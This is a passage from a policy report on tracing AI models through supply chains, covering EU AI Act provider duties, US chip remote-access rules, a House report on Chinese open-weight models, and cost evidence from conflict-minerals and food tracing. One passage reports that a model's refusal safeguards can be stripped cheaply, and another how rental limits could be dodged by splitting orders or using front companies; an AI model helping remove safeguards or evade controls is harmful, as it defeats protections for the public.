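Cursor looks like an exception. By its own figures, it used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the Kimi base, or nine times the limit. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, the guidelines suggest that it has a provider's duties, although these cover only its own changes and new training data. Cursor would find it hard to document those changes for a regulator without naming the base model.

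Article 25 sets a separate test for finished products that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applicants or emergency patients. A firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk product, substantially changes one, or gives an ordinary product a high-risk purpose. An app that only drafts notes probably isn't high-risk, but the reseller would become the provider of a high-risk product if it adapted the app to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The original app builder would have to cooperate and give the reseller the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

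Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk product to agree in writing with its suppliers on what information and technical access they will provide. Under these agreements, too, suppliers mainly pass information down the chain.

### What information travels back up

A few duties run the other way, mostly when something has gone wrong.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who must act | Who gets the information |
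|---|---|---|
| Describe the model (Article 53) | The model's developer | Application builders, and regulators on request |
| Warn of risks and serious incidents in high-risk products (Article 26) | The deploying organisation | The product's provider, its seller and the regulator |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | The high-risk product's provider | The national regulator |
| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | The developer of a systemic-risk model | The AI Office |

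Suppose the reseller's emergency app puts a patient with a heart attack at the end of the queue, and the patient dies. The clinic must immediately tell the reseller, as the product's provider, and then the regulator. The reseller must investigate and send its own report within ten days of learning about the death. But neither duty requires telling the base model's developer. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer must track serious incidents, but it may not hear about this one.

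Under the Act, the Commission can also consider the number of registered users when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. A cloud company that sells the model through its own accounts may hold much of the data for this count, but the count doesn't show how the businesses use the model.

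Most of the duties to report back from high-risk products haven't taken effect. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, says that nothing already in force was rolled back, so developers still have to write their Article 53 documents. The amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

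### American rules on chips

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 53. Its binding rules on access to AI mostly cover hardware, and rules for models are still only proposed.

| Measure | What it covers | What someone would have to find out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 licensing rule | Chips | Which remote users have ties to China and seven other places | In force |
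| November 2026 rule on remote access | Chips | Where a data centre's large customers have their headquarters | In force |
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | Rented computing | Who foreign cloud customers are | Apparently never made final |
| Distillation bill | Models | Nothing directly; it would produce guidance | Proposed in October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Models | Which Chinese models a company uses | Under discussion |
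| Bar on Chinese models in federal contract work | Models | What a contractor's models descend from | Recommended in November |

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the American end-use checks, had concluded in 2009 that export rules didn't cover cloud computing, and repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026, BIS narrowed this exception with a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by using data centres in third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

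Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about

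12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If a Malaysian data centre rented 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen, the arrangement would need a licence. But the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so the company could stay below it by renting 500 chips at each of two unconnected data centres. A front company with no visible Chinese parent could also evade the licence requirement, much as front companies have evaded controls on shipped goods.

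Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. To comply, they will have to check who ultimately owns their customers, which many resellers of API access don't do. But the rule doesn't require them to find out which model a customer runs, and someone who only sends requests to a hosted model is unlikely to occupy 760 chips.

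The same rule that tightened BIS's control over rented chips also formally removed the export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025 as part of a wider set of rules, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that the government may still try to restrict a particular model without a general rule.

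### Customer checks and pending bills

Chip exporters already have one duty to identify remote users. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for certain chips for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Applicants must list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must also run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. Because the buyer checks its own customers, an inspector would have to test those checks before relying on them, as with any buyer's end-use certificate.

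In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader duty, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The department appears never to have finalised the proposal. It would have given investigators names at one more layer of the chain, but it covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so it might not have applied to a service that only answers prompts with a fixed model.

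The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the gap for rented chips, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In October a bipartisan group proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation, according to CyberScoop's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Guidance could help API hosts recognise suspicious accounts, but it wouldn't oblige them to identify anyone. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

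### The House report on Chinese models

The strongest push to trace models in American products concerns Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compare the spread of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They write that a model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower because people can download it once, rename it and build it into other products.

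The investigators focused on three companies, whose answers show how much a company can know about models it runs itself. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' servers, and one of these, an assistant, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use, counting only those on which it had spent $5,000 or more to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or held a commercial agreement with one, so the developers had no sales record to disclose.

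The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The ban would have a narrow waiver process.

To comply with the ban, contractors would have to trace the models they use back to their origins. This would be fairly easy for a company that downloaded Qwen itself. But if a contractor's programmers use a coding assistant that a second firm built on a third firm's fine-tuned model, the contractor would need both firms to disclose accurately which model they started from. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 would not have included that information.

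Which models were covered would depend on how Congress or the government defined a Chinese-developed model. A definition limited to weights would cover an American fine-tune of Qwen. A definition that included distillation would also cover an American model trained on Qwen's outputs, though its connection to Qwen would be much harder to prove.

The ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in federal contracts offers one way to limit the burden on contractors. They must make a "reasonable inquiry" and report whether they use the equipment, but the inquiry covers only information they already have and doesn't require an audit. A similar standard for models would keep compliance costs low, but a contractor could honestly report that it uses no Chinese models just because none of its suppliers had mentioned one.

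The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb says it runs "only a limited number" of Chinese models, through approved American providers. A disclosure rule would probably work well for companies like Airbnb that choose their models, but companies that buy finished software would again depend on their suppliers to tell them which models it uses.

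### Contracts and licences as a substitute

Where no law requires disclosure or restricts use, developers rely on contracts. A developer's usage policy lists forbidden uses, and "flow-down" terms in its contracts usually require application builders to hold their own customers to that policy. Some open licences have a similar requirement. StarCoder's requires anyone who passes the model on to include its restrictions, though nearly all the applications in the July licence audit had dropped them.

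Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If the clinic uses the note-taking app for something the model's developer forbids, the reseller can cancel the clinic's subscription, but the developer may have no contract with the clinic. The developer would then have to press the cloud company, which would press the app builder, which would press the reseller. Any of them could decide to keep the customer instead. A patient harmed by the forbidden use usually couldn't enforce the developer's policy.

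A developer that hosts its own model and offers it through an API can suspend an account without going to court, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to discover a breach of the licence, identify the user and sue. US law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, because a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. If copyright doesn't protect them, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, and not someone who received a copy from a friend.

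A powerful customer can also impose terms up the supply chain. In 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would pass duties on to the suppliers of a contractor's AI. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the proposal drew more than 75 comments. Nvidia objected that the clause would exclude open models, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and couldn't accept the duties. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control.

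Both objections are reasonable when the duty concerns how a model behaves. They are weaker when the duty is to record which model a contractor used and its source, because the contractor controls that choice.

### Should firms that modify models have their own duties?

Williams and colleagues describe three ways governments could deal with firms that modify models. They could regulate those firms directly, for instance by making them test modified models for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. They could make the original developer limit risky modifications. Or they could issue voluntary guidance and clarify when the firms are liable for harm, without passing new regulation.

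Direct duties on firms that modify a model would make them keep the record of their own changes, which they know best. But there are many such firms, and some may know too little about the original model to judge the risks. The original developer knows more about the model but can't foresee every change, and might forbid harmless ones to be safe. If the developer's precautions failed, the regulator might have no power over the firm that made the change. Guidance is easy to issue, but firms can easily ignore it.

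The paper recommends that governments start with guidance, and that any regulation of original developers include some duties to limit risky modifications. Governments should then monitor the firms that modify models, and directly regulate a targeted group of them if these firms can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, had issued voluntary guidance on open models in 2024 that divided precautions among developers, firms that adapt models, hosting services and application builders.

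Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time. Her criticism concerns the duties for high-risk products, not those for modified models, but a small firm that fine-tunes a model for hiring could face both. Others doubt that regulators can enforce the existing rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect.

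The Commission's limit of one-third of the original computing power keeps the number of regulated firms manageable, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, someone could cut the refusal rate of a powerful open model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that money buys

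(4,400 / 2) × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations.

By these rough figures, the result is about a tenth of the Commission's lower fallback limit and a thousandth of the higher one. Under that test, the person who removed the safeguards wouldn't become a provider, but a firm that spent millions improving the same model's Portuguese might.

A test based on risk would fit the danger better. For example, anyone who publishes a modified version of a systemic-risk model could have to name the model it was built from and report whether that model's safeguards still work. Honest firms could do this at modest cost, and hosting sites could refuse uploads that lack this statement. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose could lie or publish on a site that doesn't require the statement, so a regulator would still have to find the model and test it.

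## What does tracing cost, and who bears the cost?

The best evidence on what tracing costs comes from the US conflict minerals rule. Companies have filed reports under it since 2014, and economists have studied what happened in the areas where the minerals are mined. The cost figures for tracing food are forecasts, and there seem to be no comparable estimates for AI models.

### What companies spent on the conflict minerals rule

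When the SEC adopted the conflict minerals rule in 2012, it expected compliance to cost $3 billion to $4 billion initially and $207 million to $609 million a year after that, according to GAO. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* (Schwartz and Nelson, 2016) examined the calculation and concluded that it was mostly guesswork. The SEC had combined two outside models, one from an industry group and one from Tulane University, and assumed that 5,994 companies would have to file reports, but only about 1,300 did.

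The high end of the estimate included $1.39 billion for audits of small suppliers, which the rule doesn't require. The low end included $1.2 billion for investigations by 278,000 suppliers, but that number was the industry group's estimate of all small and medium-sized manufacturers in the United States. The group expected only a fifth of them to handle these minerals. Counting only that fifth would have cut the $1.2 billion to about $240 million.

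In 2014 Tulane surveyed the companies that had filed and estimated a much lower total, about $710 million for the first year. The average was $545,962 per company, and $190,333 for those with revenues under $100 million, according to MSCI's *SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014). Only 112 companies answered, about 9% of those that filed. Schwartz and Nelson note that companies have an incentive to exaggerate such costs, but still consider the survey more accurate than the SEC's forecast.

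Companies spent most of the money on their own staff's time. The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High* breaks this down into $421 million for staff, $150 million for outside help, $138 million for computer systems and $650,000, less than 0.1% of the total, for independent audits of the reports. Many companies investigated only by questioning suppliers and checking the list of audited smelters.

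Costs have probably fallen since. In 2024 the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* estimated that 1,009 companies each spent about 481 hours on the report, or some 485,000 hours in total. Critics of the rule had put the work at six million hours, or about 4,600 for each of the original 1,300 companies. Setting up a system takes longer than updating it, which could explain some of the difference, but the SEC also says that its estimate doesn't come from a representative survey. Companies may also be doing less, because SEC staff said in 2017 that they wouldn't recommend action against companies that skipped the rule's due diligence requirements. That was still the position in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*.

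The six million hours and the $709 million appear in a June letter from two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who urged President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. They argue that the rule has driven American companies out of central Africa and left the minerals to China. Neither figure includes what suppliers spent answering questionnaires or what miners lost when buyers left.

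### Small firms under the food rule

FDA's *Requirement for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022) estimates that the American food tracing rule costs $570 million a year, with a range of $63 million to $2.3 billion. The rule covers about 324,000 American businesses, so the average cost is about $1,760 a year for each business. Nearly nine in ten are shops or restaurants, and about 98% are small businesses, according to GAO.

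According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress told the FDA to ensure that the health benefits would outweigh the costs. In the FDA's central estimates they do, with $780 million in health benefits and $570 million in costs. Narrower recalls and other savings for business add another $575 million in benefits. But the FDA reached these figures by assuming that the new records will cut the time it takes to trace a food by about 80%, which nobody can test until firms keep the records. When the FDA proposed a delay of two and a half years, it estimated that firms would save $73 million a year, while the public and businesses would lose $112 million in benefits.

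The FDA estimates that its exemptions for small growers cover about 63% of produce farms, which account for only about 1% of covered produce sales, and 98% of egg producers, which account for about 1% of egg sales. Exempting most farms therefore leaves only about 1% of sales out of the records.

An exempt farm may still have to keep the new records if its buyers want them. Many of the people GAO interviewed expected some businesses to keep these records for all their foods, because running two systems would be complicated and expensive. Others feared that growers and small shops would stop handling the listed foods, which include fresh tomatoes and leafy greens. The FDA agreed that some might stop, and that some firms might raise prices, but it found no evidence it could use to estimate how much consumers would pay.

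The EU's deforestation rule gives importers a similar reason to avoid small producers. An importer who needs coordinates for every plot can collect them much more cheaply from 20 plantations than from 5,000 smallholders, even if each smallholder has to supply only one point.

### What happened in the mining areas

The conflict minerals rule seems to have cost Congolese miners far more than it cost the companies that filed reports. The law still allowed companies to buy from Congo, but leaving was cheaper and safer than investigating. In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP and Nokia, said they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't show their minerals weren't funding conflict. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) reports that the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern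 Congo's tin, then stopped buying there. Up to 16% of Congo's population depended on small-scale mining.

In a study of children born before 2013, *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) estimate that the law raised the probability of infant death in villages near the targeted mines by at least 143%. They also found signs that mothers used less health care for their babies, which would fit a loss of income.

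Other economists have asked whether the law changed the fighting. In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, Parker and Vadheim (2017) compared violence in eastern Congo before and after Congress passed the law in July 2010, both in territories the law targeted and in territories it didn't. They found more looting of civilians, and more battles in areas with gold mines. Their explanation draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". An armed group that taxes a mine every week has a reason to let the miners keep working. If the mine stops earning money, the group can rob villagers instead, or fight for a gold mine, because gold is easy to smuggle.

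Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and three more years of data. Before the law, a targeted territory had a 12.7% chance of a battle in any given month. Afterwards the chance rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten gold mines, and the average targeted territory had 46.8 of them. That gives

4.68 × 1.2 ≈ 5.6 percentage points,

which is 44% above the earlier level. Looting rose by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% in the same average territory. In territories without gold mines, none of the three increased significantly.

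Later studies agree about gold but not about the other minerals:

| Study | Years covered | Areas with tin, tantalum or tungsten mines | Areas with gold mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | More looting | More battles |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | No clear increase, and weak signs of less looting | More battles, looting and attacks on civilians |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Less conflict | More conflict |
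| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | No measurable effect | More violence |

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence in the law's favour. It also reports higher demand for metal from certified smelters. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) argues against the 2024 study because it counts the law's effects from 2014, when companies first filed reports. Buyers had left years earlier, so on this view the study's "before" period already includes the boycott.

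That criticism seems sound, but Rockmore and colleagues' own results for the three minerals are less clear than their summary suggests. In one version of their analysis, the table shows significantly less violence in the territories with the fewest and the most of these mines, but the text describes an increase. Their study is also probably not independent of GAO's, which found no reduction in violence. It covers the same period and uses much the same approach, and the researchers work for the federal government.

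All of these comparisons have trouble separating the effects of the American law from those of a mining ban imposed by Congo's president, Joseph Kabila. The ban applied to small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and it covered most of the territories that researchers count as targeted by the law. It may have caused some of the early harm, although the boycott continued after the ban ended.

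### Who would pay for tracing AI models?

Identity checks lock out some lawful users along with forbidden ones. Suppose a developer has a million customers, 1,000 of them forbidden. A check stops half of the forbidden users but also wrongly turns away 2% of the others, perhaps because they have no passport or their documents don't match their accounts. The developer would lock out almost 20,000 lawful customers to stop 500 forbidden ones, or about 40 for each. These rates are invented, but whenever forbidden users are rare, even a small error rate locks out many more lawful users than forbidden ones.

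Logs create a different risk, which is that someone could steal patients' conversations. If the note-taking app handles 10,000 visits a month, a host that keeps requests for 30 days always has conversations from about 10,000 visits on file, and one that keeps them for 55 days has about 18,000. If the app builder, the cloud company and the developer each keep a copy, a thief could steal the conversations from any of the three. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection. If the codes are hashes of email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the builder mixed in a secret value first. A transcript that mentions a rare disease and a small town can also be enough to identify the patient.

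Application builders have a commercial reason to withhold information. The developer that supplies their model may sell a competing product, or decide to after seeing which products do well. A list of an app's customers, with their countries and sign-up dates, helps with tracing but would also help a rival's sales team. A builder may therefore leave the optional fields empty even without proof that a developer has misused such a list. Firms in the minerals trade behave similarly. ITSCI, for example, wouldn't release production figures for individual mines, citing confidentiality.

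Much of the cost of keeping records is fixed, so it burdens small organisations most. In the Tulane survey, the average cost for smaller companies equals about 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales. The average for all companies equals 0.01% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales. Volunteers who publish models have no revenue to cover such costs. An extra half hour of documentation for each of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face would add up to about a million hours, twice what the SEC estimates all conflict minerals reports take each year.

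Exempting rarely used models would remove most of that work, as the exemption for small farms does. This would be safe for defect warnings, since few people would fail to receive one. But an obscure model with its safeguards removed can spread to any number of users, while a small farm can make only a limited number of people ill.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Hosts can publish summaries instead of letting staff read individual requests. Anthropic's tests of Clio give reasonable evidence that summaries can measure use, but summaries are less suitable for finding a particular person. The host's software must still process the original text, so a hospital that doesn't trust the host gains little.

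Another option is to apply strict checks only to the most capable models or to sensitive work such as cybersecurity. Google's logging rules for Claude already work roughly this way. A student could then get essay help from an ordinary model without showing a passport. Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests that limits tied to dangerous abilities affect determined users, even if they then try other models. But this approach depends on the developer correctly judging which models are dangerous, and it exposes harmless work on those models, such as a hospital's notes, to logging.

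Under a third approach, like the one-step rule for food, each firm keeps its own records and opens them only when a regulator or court has a reason to ask. No firm has the whole list, so this protects patients and trade secrets better than a central database. The horsemeat investigation is the best evidence that this approach can work, but the American test of 40 food products showed how easily poor record-keeping can make it fail. A regulator using it for AI would need to test it with practice requests, and firms would have to keep basic account and version records for longer than they keep prompts.

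### When users move to an untraced supply

Strict tracing can push people towards suppliers that don't trace. According to Stoop and colleagues, Chinese buyers unaffected by the American law kept buying Congolese tin, tantalum and tungsten after others left, but at a very large discount. Armed groups turned to gold, and some to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil.

Users of AI models can switch more easily than a miner can find a new buyer. They can go to a relay, a host that asks fewer questions or an open-weight model on their own machines. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and the host detects 60% of them, or 600. Stricter checks raise the rate to 80%, but 400 of the 1,000 move to private copies of an open model, where the host can't detect anyone. It now finds 80% of the remaining 600, which is 480, fewer than before. With these invented rates, the stricter checks find more people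 only if less than a quarter of the misusers leave:

0.8 × (1 − *s*) > 0.6, so *s* < 0.25,

where *s* is the share who leave.

Besides detecting misuse, the checks can leave people who avoid them with worse options. Chinese buyers demanded a discount on untraced ore, so its sellers earned less. People who leave a hosted model may also have to accept something worse, since a private copy may be less capable and the largest open models need hardware that few people own. If an open model is just as good for the task, a misuser loses almost nothing by switching. The growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that many users already find them good enough.

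Lawful users may leave too, sometimes for good reasons. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers to keep transcripts off another company's. But if the developer later finds that the model drops the word "no" from medical notes, the developer won't know to warn the hospital.
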